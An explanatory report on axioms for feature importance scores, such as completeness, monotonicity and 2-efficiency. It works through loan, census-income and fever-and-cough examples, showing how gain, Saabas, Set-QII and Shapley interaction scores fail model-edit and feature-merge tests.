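# Why explanation methods that violate axioms behave unpredictably on high-dimensional models

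## Feature importance scores and the axioms proposed for them

A feature importance score is a number that represents how much one input, or one group of inputs, contributed to a machine learning model's output. Lenders, insurers and hospitals use models too complex for a person to follow step by step, and the scores provide a short explanation of a single decision. If a method returns one score for each input feature, the list of scores is called a *feature attribution*.

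Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to compute such lists, and the results often disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Nobody has a correct list to compare them against. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, looked for an experiment that would show which list is right, but gave up because when a score looked odd, they could not tell whether the method, the model or the altered test inputs were at fault. They turned instead to *axioms*, which are properties that a scoring method must have on every model and every input. A proof can establish that a method satisfies an axiom, and one counterexample is enough to show that it doesn't.

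### A loan model with three inputs

Suppose a lender's model takes three facts about an applicant as input: steady income, low debt and a clean repayment record. Each input is 1 if true and 0 if false. The model outputs 1 (approve) when all three are true and 0 (refuse) otherwise, so it computes their logical AND. If an applicant is approved, how much did the income contribute?

The question can't be answered without a *baseline*, the reference input whose values stand in for features treated as absent. Here the baseline is an applicant with none of the three features, whom the model refuses. Patel, Strobel and Zick (2020), in *High Dimensional Model Explanations*, mention two common choices for loan models: a vector of zeros, such as an applicant with no money in the bank, and a vector of population averages. The choice matters a good deal. If the baseline applicant already has a steady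 income, income does not differ between the two people, so it gets no credit and the other two features share all the credit for the decision.

A *coalition* is a set of features treated as present while the others are absent. The *value function* is the rule that gives the model's output, or its change from the baseline, for each coalition. Patel and colleagues write it as

$$v(S) = f(x_S, x'_{N \setminus S}) - f(x')$$

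where $f$ is the model, $x$ the applicant, $x'$ the baseline and $N$ the set of all features. Features in the coalition $S$ keep the applicant's values and the rest take the baseline's. In the loan model $v$ equals 1 for the coalition of all three features and 0 for the seven others, counting the empty one. Other value functions are in use. Some average the output over many baselines drawn from the data, and some average it over the people who share the applicant's values on the features in $S$; Sarpong and Commey point out that these two agree in general only when the features are statistically independent.

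Much of this vocabulary comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how players might divide what they earn together. Features correspond to the players, and the change in the model's output corresponds to their earnings.

### Marginal effects and two ways to average them

The *marginal effect* of a feature $i$ is the change in value when it joins a coalition $S$, $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$. In the loan model, income can join four coalitions. Adding it to low debt and clean record together turns a refusal into an approval, so its effect is 1. Adding it to either of them alone, or to the empty coalition, has an effect of 0. A scoring method has to combine these four effects into a single score.

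The crudest rule, leave-one-out, keeps only a feature's marginal effect on the full set of other features. In the AND model, it gives each of the three features a score of 1, so the scores total 3 although the output changed by only 1. *Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) uses the same model as its counterexample. Leave-one-out can also give scores that are too low. Patel and colleagues describe an applicant with an income of 20,000 and debts of 90,000, for whom correcting either figure alone might not produce a loan. Both features would then score zero, though it would be unreasonable to claim that neither had an effect.

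The *Shapley value* averages a feature's marginal effect over all the orders in which features can join. With $n$ features it is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The fraction is the probability that, in a random order, exactly the members of $S$ come before feature $i$. Three features can join in six orders. Income changes the decision only when it comes last, which happens in two of the six, so its Shapley value is 1/3.

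The *Banzhaf value* gives every coalition equal weight:

$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

Income has an effect of 1 on one coalition out of four, which makes its Banzhaf value 1/4.

Neither number records that income is useless without the other two facts. To capture joint effects one needs the *discrete derivative*, the joint effect of a set of features on a coalition after the effects of its smaller subsets are removed. For a pair $i, j$ joining a coalition $T$ it is

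$$v(T \cup \{i,j\}) - v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T \cup \{j\}) + v(T).$$

When income and debt are added for an applicant with a clean record, the discrete derivative is $1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1$, so all of the effect is joint. For a lender who accepts either a guarantor or a house as security, it is $1 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -1$, because the second form of security adds nothing to the first. For a set $A$ of any size, the formula is $\sum_{L \subseteq A} (-1)^{|A|-|L|}\, v(T \cup L)$, which reduces to the marginal effect when $A$ is a single feature. An *interaction index* scores sets of features as well as single ones, often by averaging discrete derivatives, as the Banzhaf interaction index does.

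### The axioms and where they came from

The same few axioms recur throughout the literature, under several names.

| Axiom | Requirement | Example with the loan model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness (efficiency, local accuracy) | The scores add up to the output minus the baseline output. | The applicant gets 1 and the baseline 0, so the three scores total 1. |
| Null feature (dummy, null player) | A feature that never changes the value scores zero. | The form asks for a postcode and the model ignores it: postcode scores 0. |
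| Linearity | The scores for a weighted sum of models are the same weighted sum of their scores. | A lender averages two models, so income's score is the average of its scores in the two. |
| Monotonicity (consistency) | If a feature or set has larger effects in one model than in another, its score is larger too. | A new model outputs 2 where the old one output 1, so income's score rises. |
| Generalized 2-efficiency | When two features are merged into one, the merged score equals the sum of the two. | Income and debt become one field, "affordability", which scores what the two scored together. |
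| Sensitivity | If input and baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature's score is not zero. | Two applicants differ only in debt and only one gets a loan, so debt cannot score 0. |
| Implementation invariance | Two networks that compute the same function receive the same scores. | Two lenders build the same rule with different networks, and income scores the same in both. |

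The first five axioms come from cooperative game theory. *Shapley value*, Sobolev's entry in the *Encyclopedia of Mathematics*, lists the three axioms that Lloyd Shapley set out in 1953: efficiency, symmetry and additivity. Additivity is linearity for unweighted sums. Symmetry requires that relabelling the players only relabels the scores, so two features with interchangeable roles score the same. Efficiency applies to any set $T$ of players such that nobody outside $T$ ever affects the value, and it requires the scores of the members of $T$ to add up to exactly $v(T)$. When $T$ includes every player, this is completeness. Efficiency also implies the null-feature axiom, because adding an idle player to $T$ leaves the total unchanged, so that player must score zero. Shapley proved that only one formula satisfies all three axioms.

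Monotonicity dates from work by Young in 1985, and Lundberg and Lee (2017) brought it into machine learning as "consistency" in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) gives both names. In Lundberg and Lee's version, a feature's score cannot fall if its effects grow or stay the same. Patel and colleagues use a stricter condition, under which the score must rise if no effect shrinks and at least one grows. Lehrer proposed 2-efficiency in 1988, and Grabisch and Roubens generalized it to sets in 1999. In the general form, if two features are merged into one, then for any set $S$ of other features, the score of $S$ together with the merged feature equals the sum of the scores of $S$ with each of the two original features.

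Sensitivity and implementation invariance come from a 2017 paper on neural networks by Sundararajan and colleagues. Implementation invariance had little reason to appear in game theory, where a game is just a table of values. But a neural network can compute the same function with two different settings of its internal parameters. Training may end at either one depending on the starting point, and Sundararajan and colleagues thought it undesirable for the scores to depend on which. Their paper also uses completeness, linearity and the null-feature axiom, which it credits to others. Completeness is stronger than sensitivity, at least when features equal to the baseline score zero, because a single feature that differs from the baseline must then account for the whole change in the output.

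Axiom names differ between papers, which can confuse readers. Sundararajan and colleagues call the null-feature axiom "sensitivity (b)", while *Improved Feature Importance Computations for Tree Models* (2021) calls it "sensitivity".

### Two axioms that cannot both hold

If the lender merges income and debt into a single field, affordability, which is either present or absent as a whole, the model becomes an AND of two features. Each feature has a marginal effect of 0 when the other is absent and 1 when it is present, so its Shapley and Banzhaf values are both 1/2.

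| Method | Each of the three features | Total | Income plus debt, before merging | Affordability, after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 1/3 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Banzhaf | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The Banzhaf value satisfies 2-efficiency but violates completeness, since its scores can total 3/4 when the model's output changes by 1. The Shapley value satisfies completeness but not 2-efficiency, and leave-one-out satisfies neither.

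No method can obey symmetry, completeness and 2-efficiency together. Symmetry and completeness require a method to give each feature 1/3 on the three-feature AND and 1/2 on the two-feature AND. Merging two features of the three-feature AND produces the two-feature AND, so 2-efficiency would require 1/3 + 1/3 = 1/2. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (Witter, Liu and Musco, 2025) places the Shapley and Banzhaf values in one family of weighted averages, in which the weight of a marginal effect depends only on the size of the coalition. Every member of that family obeys symmetry, linearity and the null-feature axiom. The Shapley value also obeys completeness, while the Banzhaf value obeys 2-efficiency instead.

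Which axiom to give up depends on how the scores are used. Sundararajan and colleagues defend completeness when people use the model's output as a quantity, such as when an insurer sets a premium from credit data. A customer charged 200 more than the baseline can reasonably expect the listed reasons to total 200. *Improved Feature Importance Computations for Tree Models* questions why the order of features should matter, since (man, 40) and (40, man) describe the same person, and recommends Banzhaf values where order is unimportant. The choice may matter less for rankings than for totals, because Shapley and Banzhaf values often rank features similarly on tree models, according to *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026).

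Researchers also disagree about whether the merging test is fair. Patel and colleagues hold that treating two features as one, without changing the model, should not change the explanation. Naudot and colleagues argue that regrouping the features creates a different game, and that scores from different groupings are not directly comparable. They therefore do not consider the fall from 2/3 to 1/2 an error.

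### LIME and SHAP

Studies of these failures often examine LIME, a method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin proposed in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). LIME switches off random parts of an input, such as words or patches of an image, and records the model's output for each altered copy. It then fits a linear model with a limited number of features to those records, giving more weight to copies close to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the importance scores.

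Lundberg and Lee proposed SHAP, which scores each feature by its Shapley value. The value function is the model's expected output given the features that are present. The exact sum has too many terms to compute for most models, so SHAP usually estimates it, for instance with a weighted linear regression called Kernel SHAP.

Kernel SHAP and LIME are similar methods that differ mainly in their regression weights. Lundberg and Lee derived the weights that make the regression return Shapley values. LIME uses weights chosen by rule of thumb, and Lundberg and Lee showed that such choices can violate completeness, monotonicity, or both. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SHAP among the methods that satisfy implementation invariance.

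### Two senses of "high-dimensional"

In most of machine learning, a high-dimensional model is one with many input features. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 of them. Patel and colleagues instead call an explanation high-dimensional when it scores sets of features, up to every subset. The loan model has only three features, but a full explanation of it in this second sense contains seven scores, one for each non-empty set. For the image, scoring only the pairs of pixels would require almost 50 million scores.

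The same arithmetic applies to both senses. Each feature is either in a coalition or out of it, so $d$ features give $2^d$ coalitions. That is 8 for the loan model and about a million for 20 features. Sarpong and Commey put the general limit of exact Shapley computation at roughly 20 features, though Witter and colleagues note that the structure of linear models and decision trees permits shortcuts. For 100 features, a computer that evaluated a billion coalitions a second would need about 40 trillion years. For the image, the number of coalitions is $2^{10000}$, which has 3,011 digits.

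Enumeration is therefore impractical for finding faulty scores on a large model. To confirm that a feature's score should be zero, an auditor who can only query the model would have to compare every coalition with and without that feature, because the feature might change the output in only one of them. If the lender's rule had 30 conditions, income would change the decision in exactly one of about 537 million coalitions of the other features. Its Shapley value would be 1/30 and its Banzhaf value about two billionths. An auditor who drew a million of those coalitions at random, each equally likely, would have about a 1 in 500 chance of finding the one where income changes the decision. This is why researchers look for failures on small models whose correct scores they can work out by hand, or make a known change to a large model and observe how the scores change.

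### What "unpredictable" means

Patel and colleagues report that, in experiments, measures that violate their axioms "behave in an unpredictable manner". In this report, a score is unpredictable if it changes when it should not, or does not change when it should. Even a method that returns the same wrong zero on every run is unpredictable in this sense, because someone who knows exactly how the model changed still could not foresee the score.

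The axioms specify how scores should respond to certain changes. Implementation invariance covers changes that should leave a score the same, 2-efficiency covers changes that should leave a sum of scores the same, and monotonicity covers changes that should move a score. Because the axioms conflict, whether a score is wrong depends on which axioms one accepts. The Shapley score for affordability, for example, is wrong under 2-efficiency but right under completeness. Monotonicity is easier to agree on, since the Shapley and Banzhaf values both satisfy it and hardly anyone would defend a score that stays the same when a model relies more on a feature.

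## Scores that fail to rise when a model relies more on a feature

Decision trees are useful for finding violations of monotonicity because a person can change one number in a tree by hand and work out exactly which features now matter more. A decision tree puts an input through a series of yes-or-no tests, whose answers lead to one of several endpoints, called leaves. The number at that leaf is the model's output.

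### An income tree with one altered leaf

Patel and colleagues trained a decision tree with three levels of tests on the Adult dataset, a benchmark for predicting from census records whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. The tree classified 84% of the test cases correctly. A forest of 50 deeper trees classified 86% correctly, so a model small enough to read was almost as accurate.

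One person they examined is 32 and married, with an education level of 13 and a capital gain (profit from selling assets) of 6,021. The baseline is an unmarried 37-year-old with an education level of 10 and no capital gain. The tree outputs 1.00 for the person and 0.03 for the baseline. Patel and colleagues then changed the value of a single leaf, the one for married people with a high education level and a low capital gain, from 0.67 to 0.01.

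| Features that take the person's values | Original tree | Altered tree |
|---|---|---|
| Age, education | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Age, education, marital status | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| Age, education, capital gain | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| All four | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the original tree, marriage alone takes a well-educated person most of the way to a high output. In the altered tree it is worthless without a capital gain, so the two features now depend on each other much more. The discrete derivative of the pair, on the coalition of age and education, measures how much. In the original tree it is

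$$1.00 - 0.67 - 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.33$$

and in the altered tree

$$1.00 - 0.01 - 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.99.$$

On no coalition does it fall. Monotonicity, in the strict form that Patel and colleagues use, therefore requires the pair's score to rise.

They tested this on Set-QII, their name for a score based on a 2016 proposal by Datta, Sen and Zick. Set-QII resets a set of features to the baseline and records how far the output drops:

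$$Q(S) = f(x) - f(x_{N \setminus S},\, x'_S).$$

For a single feature, this is the leave-one-out rule. For marital status and capital gain together, the score is 1.00 − 0.15 = 0.85 in both the original and the altered tree. The calculation uses two outputs of the model, one with all four features present and one with only age and education. The leaf that changed lies on neither path, so its output doesn't affect the score.

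Patel and colleagues report that the Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices, which average the discrete derivative over coalitions, both rose after the edit. The formulas also fix the size of the rise. The derivative grows by 0.66 whenever education is present and stays the same otherwise, and both indices give exactly half their weight to coalitions that include education, so each should go up by 0.33. (Patel and colleagues say that the derivative changes only when age is present too, but three levels of tests leave no room for age on the path to that leaf.)

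An index can satisfy many axioms and still fail to rise when a model relies more on a set of features. Patel and colleagues consider a model that outputs $c\,x_1x_2x_3$, such as an image classifier that responds only when three patches of the image are all visible. As $c$ grows, patches 1 and 2 together add more to the output when patch 3 is visible. But the Shapley-Taylor index, which extends the Shapley value to sets, gives that pair a score of 0 for every $c$ when it is computed for sets of up to three features. For sets below the maximum size, the index uses only the discrete derivative at the empty coalition, where patch 3 is missing. With a maximum size of two, the Shapley-Taylor index gives the pair $c/3$. The Banzhaf interaction index gives it $c/2$.

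### Fever, cough and the order of the tests

Set-QII is fairly obscure, but *gain*, which has the opposite problem of moving in the wrong direction, is one of the most widely used scores. It comes from 1984 work on decision trees by Breiman and colleagues. A tree-building algorithm chooses each test to reduce the prediction error on the training data, and a feature's gain is the total reduction from all the tests on that feature. *Split count*, a cruder score, is the number of tests that use the feature. Both scores describe a whole dataset instead of a single prediction, and people use them on *tree ensembles*, models that add up or average the outputs of many trees.

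In *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) built the counterexample from two small trees that predict a patient's risk of disease. Fever and cough define four groups of equal size, and each group's true risk equals the tree's output.

| Group | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither symptom | 0 | 0 |
| Fever only | 0 | 0 |
| Cough only | 0 | 10 |
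| Both | 80 | 90 |

Model B adds 10 points to Model A's output for anyone with a cough, so it relies more on cough. Model A tests fever before cough, but Model B tests cough first because cough is now the more informative symptom.

*Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), an earlier version of the work, measures gain as the reduction in mean squared error, which is enough to derive the scores. Before any test, the best prediction in Model A is the average risk, 20. The squared errors are 400 for three of the groups and 3,600 for the fourth, so their mean is 1,200. The fever test separates two groups with a risk of 0 from two with risks of 0 and 80. The error for the first pair is now zero. For the second pair, the best prediction is 40 and each squared error is 1,600. The mean over all four groups is now 800, so fever's gain is 400. The cough test then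 removes the remaining error, so its gain is 800.

In Model B the average is 25 and the initial mean squared error is (625 + 625 + 225 + 4,225)/4 = 1,425. The cough test separates the two groups at 0 from the groups at 10 and 90, which average 50. The latter two each have a squared error of 1,600, so the mean across all four groups is again 800. Cough's gain is 1,425 − 800 = 625, and fever's is the remaining 800.

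So cough's gain falls from 800 to 625 when the model relies on it more. Fever's gain doubles, although fever has the same effects in both models. In each, learning that a patient has a fever raises the expected risk by 20 if nothing else is known about the patient, and by 40 if the patient is known to have a cough.

The same outputs determine the other scores that Lundberg and colleagues compared. To explain one prediction, the Saabas method follows the patient's path down the tree and credits each feature with the change in expected output where the tree tests that feature. Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values among the patients and measures how much the error grows. The permutation figures below are the expected increase in mean squared error when a shuffle changes half of the values.

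| Score | Cough, Model A | Cough, Model B | Fever, Model A | Fever, Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | 800 | 625 | 400 | 800 |
| Split count | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Saabas, patient with both symptoms | 40 | 25 | 20 | 40 |
| SHAP, patient with both symptoms | 30 | 35 | 30 | 30 |
| SHAP, mean size over all patients | 20 | 25 | 20 | 20 |
| Permutation | 1,600 | 2,050 | 1,600 | 1,600 |

Gain, split count and Saabas all lower the score for cough and raise the score for fever. SHAP and permutation raise the score for cough and leave the score for fever unchanged, which matches how the model changed.

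The order of the tests causes the difference. When an output depends on two features together, the first test adds little on its own, and the later test gets most of the credit. Rebuilding Model B with fever first, without changing its outputs, gives cough a gain of 1,025 and fever a gain of 400. When both models use the same order, cough's gain rises from Model A to Model B, from 800 to 1,025 with fever first and from 400 to 625 with cough first. In the original trees it falls from 800 to 625 only because greater reliance on cough moved the cough test to the top.

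Fever and cough tie as the first test in Model A, since either would reduce the error by 400, so the choice of fever is arbitrary. This tie makes the problem worse, although one could object that it makes Model A a special case. Suppose the bonus for a cough is $b$ points instead of 10. Any positive $b$, however small, makes cough the better first test, and cough's gain becomes $(40+b)^2/4$. The gain drops from 800 to just over 400 as soon as $b$ exceeds zero and doesn't return to 800 until $b$ is about 16.6. Someone who saw only the gain scores would conclude that relying slightly more on cough had nearly halved its importance.

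SHAP avoids the problem by averaging over both orders. Lundberg and Lee suggested applying the same idea to gain as future work. On these two trees, averaging the gain scores from the two orders would give cough 600 in Model A and 825 in Model B, and fever 600 in both.

### Evidence from larger models

Lundberg and colleagues ran several experiments to show that the difference matters beyond a two-symptom example. In one, they showed the Model A tree to 34 people recruited online, without selecting for machine learning expertise, and asked them to divide the 60-point rise in risk between fever and cough. Most often, people divided it equally, as SHAP does. Fewer gave more to fever, the first test, and fewer still gave more to cough, as Saabas does. The participants never saw Model B, so their answers support symmetry in an AND but don't directly test monotonicity.

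Another experiment used a model of 50 trees that rated the sentiment of tweets about airlines from 1,686 word features. For each of 2,928 test tweets, the researchers took the feature that a method ranked as the most negative, replaced its value with the value from a random training tweet, and recorded how much the sentiment score rose. Replacing the features chosen by SHAP produced the largest total rise. Gain was at a disadvantage, however, because it gives a single ranking for the whole dataset and so selected the same word, "thank", for every tweet. Permutation importance, which does respect monotonicity, had the same disadvantage and also selected "thank". Saabas was the only fair comparison because, like SHAP, it scores each tweet separately.

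They also grouped people by their explanations instead of their raw data, expecting people with similar scores to have similar model outputs. For 2,000 people from a census income dataset, groups based on SHAP scores accounted for more of the variation in the model's output than groups based on Saabas scores. The advantage was larger on a dataset with 200 gene-expression features and cognitive scores related to Alzheimer's disease.

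These experiments suggest that SHAP scores are more useful than Saabas scores on models with hundreds or thousands of features. Saabas scores' failure of monotonicity is one plausible reason among several, but none of the experiments involved changing a model and measuring how the scores respond. The evidence for that failure is still the pair of small trees, which is sufficient because one counterexample shows that a method violates an axiom.

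The practical objection to SHAP used to be the computing time it needed. The 2018 work includes Tree SHAP, an algorithm that uses the structure of the trees to compute exact scores in time that grows with the square of their depth. It took 0.08 seconds to explain one prediction of a model with 1,000 trees and 100 features.

### What tree libraries report today

In 2017, Lundberg and Lee wrote that three popular packages, XGBoost, scikit-learn and gbm, all reported gain by default. Defaults now vary. In XGBoost's *Python API Reference* for version 3.1, the main importance function returns split count by default. An older XGBoost source listing sets gain as the default for its separate scikit-learn-style interface, but more recent documentation lists the same options without stating the default. The R version of XGBoost prints gain and split frequency side by side. LightGBM defaults to split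 count. ELI5, a tool that explains models from other libraries, uses gain for XGBoost models and a path method like Saabas for single predictions.

Changing the default from gain to split count does not make the scores monotonic, since cough's split count fell from 2 to 1. XGBoost provides exact SHAP values for individual predictions, but only if the user requests them.

The word "gain" can also mean different things. In XGBoost, the "gain" option is the average reduction per test, while "total_gain" is the sum. On the fever and cough trees, the average for cough rises from 400 to 625, as it should, but only because Model A's tree contains a second, nearly useless cough test for patients without fever. That test halves Model A's average. With it pruned, the average again falls, from 800 to 625.

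### Right answers to narrower questions

A defender of Set-QII or gain can reply that each score correctly measures something, and that the mistake lies with readers who take it to measure something else.

For Set-QII the reply is a good one. If the person in the income example wants to know how much the output would drop without both the marriage and the capital gain, the answer is 0.85 in either tree. Nor does Set-QII lose the interaction entirely. Patel and colleagues write that it "cannot distinguish between the two trees", but this is true only of its scores for pairs. By their own definition, capital gain alone scores 1.00 − 0.67 = 0.33 in the original tree and 1.00 − 0.01 = 0.99 in the altered one. The discrete derivative can even be recovered from three Set-QII scores:

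$$Q(\text{marriage}) + Q(\text{gain}) - Q(\text{marriage, gain}).$$

That comes to 0.85 + 0.33 − 0.85 = 0.33 before the edit and 0.85 + 0.99 − 0.85 = 0.99 after it. The pair's score is a total effect, so it is a mistake to read it as an interaction. But the repair recovers the derivative only on the coalition where every other feature is present. If the edit had changed the leaf for married people with *low* education and low capital gain, the interaction between marriage and capital gain would have changed too, but all three scores would have stayed the same.

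Using a single baseline also contributes to the failure. The original 2016 proposal instead replaces the features with random values. Some draws would combine marriage with a low capital gain, reach the altered leaf and raise the score.

Gain is harder to defend. It measures only how much the tests on cough reduced the training error in this particular tree, given the tests above them, which someone debugging a tree-building algorithm may well want to know. But most people use gain to compare features, and Lundberg and colleagues note that several methods for choosing which features to keep are based on it. Suppose a clinic can record only one symptom for Model B's patients. Gain ranks fever above cough, 800 to 625. Yet a tree with only the cough test has a mean squared error of 800, compared with 1,025 for a tree with only the fever test. A clinic that followed the ranking would choose the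 worse symptom even in terms of error reduction, which is what gain measures.

Gain also favours features that offer more places to split. Zhou and Hooker describe this bias in *Unbiased Measurement of Feature Importance in Tree-Based Methods* and correct it with data that the algorithm didn't use in training. NeuroData's library guide, *Oblique Random Forests*, warns of the same bias and points users to permutation importance. *Individualized and Global Feature Attributions for Gradient Boosted Trees* proposes another family of scores that use held-out data. These corrections deal with noise that the tree has mistaken for a pattern, but they don't address the order of the tests. The fever and cough trees contain no noise, and a fresh sample with the same four equal groups would again give cough gains of 800 and 625.

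### Editing the model to test the score

Researchers found both failures by changing a model in a known direction and checking whether the score moved the same way. Anyone who can alter a model can repeat this *model-edit test* without a correct list of scores to compare against.

The edit has to increase the marginal effect of the chosen feature on at least one coalition and reduce it on none. For a set of features, the tester uses the discrete derivative instead of the marginal effect. The tester then recomputes the score with the same input, baseline and random seed. A lower score violates every version of monotonicity, while an unchanged score violates only some. The unchanged 0.85 violates the strict axiom of Patel and colleagues but would satisfy the looser one in Lundberg and Lee's SHAP paper. Gain's drop from 800 to 625 violates both.

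A tester can make a suitable edit to a model of any size. If a feature is either present or absent, the tester can add a fixed bonus $b$ to the output whenever it is present, as Model B does for cough. This raises the feature's marginal effect by $b$ on every coalition and leaves the effects of all other features unchanged. The feature's Shapley and Banzhaf values should both rise by exactly $b$, so the tester can check the size of the change as well as its direction.

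That edit cannot expose every fault. Adding a bonus for having both a marriage and a capital gain would raise the pair's Set-QII score by the full amount, so Set-QII would pass. Patel and colleagues found the fault because their edit left the explained prediction unchanged and altered only an output that Set-QII never uses. A thorough test therefore needs several edits, including some that affect only intermediate coalitions.

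Testers also need to calculate each edit's effect on each score separately. The altered income leaf strengthens the interactions of capital gain with marriage and with education. It weakens the interaction between marriage and education, because those two features together now produce 0.01 instead of 0.67. A tester who expected every score to rise would wrongly fault a method that reported this decrease.

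Gain and split count require more care because they depend on how the tree was built as well as on its outputs. One has to add the bonus to the training labels and rebuild the tree, which can change both the order of the tests and the function. Rebuilding the edited tree with the old order, as with the 1,025 above, shows whether the new function or the new order changed the score.

When nobody can query or alter the model, researchers can edit the data instead. Sliwinski, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *Axiomatic Characterization of Data-Driven Influence Measures for Classification*, define monotonicity for scores that use only a list of past decisions. Suppose someone argues that a bank refused an applicant because of old age. Adding an older applicant whom the bank also refused should never lower the score for age, and adding an older applicant whom it accepted should never raise it. This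 definition applies only to features with a natural order, such as age, income or education level, and doesn't easily extend to features like profession.

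## Interaction scores that change when two features are merged

This test merges two features instead of changing the model, as the previous tests did. Both features then take the applicant's values or both take the baseline's. Generalized 2-efficiency requires the merged score to equal the sum of the two original scores. The Shapley value failed this test on the loan model, and scores for pairs of features can fail it too.

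### Two ways to average a joint effect

Guillermo Owen proposed a score for pairs in 1972, and Grabisch and Roubens extended it to sets of any size in 1999. Write $\Delta_S v(T)$ for the discrete derivative of a set $S$ on a coalition $T$. The *Shapley interaction index* is

$$I_{\text{Sh}}(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus S}\frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-|S|)!}{(n-|S|+1)!}\,\Delta_S v(T)$$

and the *Banzhaf interaction index* is

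$$I_{\text{Bz}}(S)=\frac{1}{2^{\,n-|S|}}\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus S}\Delta_S v(T).$$

For a single feature, these are the Shapley and Banzhaf values. The Shapley version treats $S$ as one player and has all players join in a random order. It averages the derivative over the coalitions that could form before $S$ joins, so every coalition size gets the same total weight. The Banzhaf version gives every coalition the same weight.

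Suppose the lender adds a fourth condition, a permanent address. Income and low debt now have a joint effect only when the clean record and the address are both present, which is one of four coalitions. The Shapley weight of that coalition is 1/3 and the Banzhaf weight is 1/4. If the lender merges debt and record into one field, "credit history", the model becomes an AND of three features. Income and credit history have a joint effect only when the address is present, and the weight of that coalition is 1/2 under both indices.

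| Index | Income and debt | Income and record | Sum | Income and credit history, after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The Banzhaf scores match because their weights are equal. In the sum of the two original scores, income's effect on any coalition with exactly one of debt and the record appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the two terms cancel. This leaves the coalitions with both features or neither, which are the only ones that exist after the merger. Shapley weights vary with coalition size, so the two terms don't cancel.

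By the same formulas, the two separate Shapley pair scores on an AND of $r$ features add up to $(r-3)/((r-1)(r-2))$ more than the merged score. The difference is zero for three features and 1/6 for four. Shapley pair scores therefore pass the merge test on any model whose joint effects involve at most three features at a time.

### Two columns with the same education

Patel and colleagues ran the merge test on the 50-tree forest they had trained on census data. The dataset records each person's schooling in two equivalent columns, Education Level and Education Number. They computed the Shapley interaction of each column with marital status, merged the two columns, and computed the interaction again for the merged column.

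| Person | Level and marital status | Number and marital status | Sum | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.068 | 0.050 | −0.018 | −0.077 |
| 2 | −0.032 | 0.123 | 0.091 | 0.161 |
| 3 | −0.028 | 0.118 | 0.090 | 0.154 |
| 4 | −0.066 | 0.041 | −0.025 | −0.077 |
| 5 | −0.044 | 0.170 | 0.126 | 0.230 |

For all five people, the merged score was 1.7 to 4.3 times as far from zero as the sum of the two original scores, and it lay outside the range of those scores. For person 2, one column had a negative interaction with marital status and the other had an interaction of 0.123, but the merged column had an interaction of 0.161. For interactions with capital gain, the differences between the merged score and the sum were smaller, from 0.005 to 0.014, but the sign changed for person 1, from a sum of −0.001 to a merged score of 0.013.

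Merging lowered the score in the loan model, but here it sometimes raised it. The direction depends on the joint effects among four or more features, which can be positive or negative, and trees up to ten levels deep can contain many such effects. A coalition that contains only one of the duplicate columns describes an impossible person, with a master's degree in one column and the baseline's schooling in the other. The separate Shapley scores depend partly on the forest's predictions for such people, but the sum of the separate Banzhaf scores does not, because those predictions cancel in the sum.

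Patel and colleagues picked these five people as illustrations, so the table shows that the failure occurs in a realistic model but not how often. Naudot and colleagues would not call it a failure, because they regard regrouped features as a different game, so to them 0.091 and 0.161 are answers to different questions. That defence is reasonable if an analyst chose the grouping on purpose, but it is weaker here because the grouping depends on whether someone happened to leave a duplicate column in a dataset.

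Other changes of representation also affect Shapley scores. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, found that sorting a continuous feature into bins could substantially change its importance without changing the classifier. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) confirms this for a large majority of individual predictions, even though the predicted class changed in only 0.8% to 5.8% of cases. The feature rankings barely changed, however, so this is less of a problem for someone who only wants to know which features matter most.

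Anyone who can query a model can repeat the merge test. The tester scores two features separately, then merges them by switching them on and off together, scores them again with the same input and baseline, and compares the result with the sum of the separate scores. If the scores are estimates, the tester should first repeat the calculation without merging to see how much they vary by chance. The choice of features also matters, because a Shapley pair score will pass if the features take part only in small joint effects.

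### Words that a tokenizer splits

A language model receives text as *tokens*, which are whole words or parts of words produced by a program called a tokenizer. Patel and colleagues give the example of a film review containing "isn't" and "absolutely". One tokenizer might keep both words whole, while another might split them into "is", "n't", "absolut" and "ely". Under 2-efficiency, the scores of "is" and "n't" add up to the score that "isn't" would have as one token.

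Shapley values offer no such guarantee, so a word can gain importance simply because the tokenizer cuts it into more pieces. Suppose a classifier responds only when "isn't" and "terrible" are both present. If a tokenizer splits "isn't" in two and the model needs both halves, then, as in the loan model, the total for "isn't" rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and the score for "terrible" drops from 1/2 to 1/3, although "terrible" itself has not changed.

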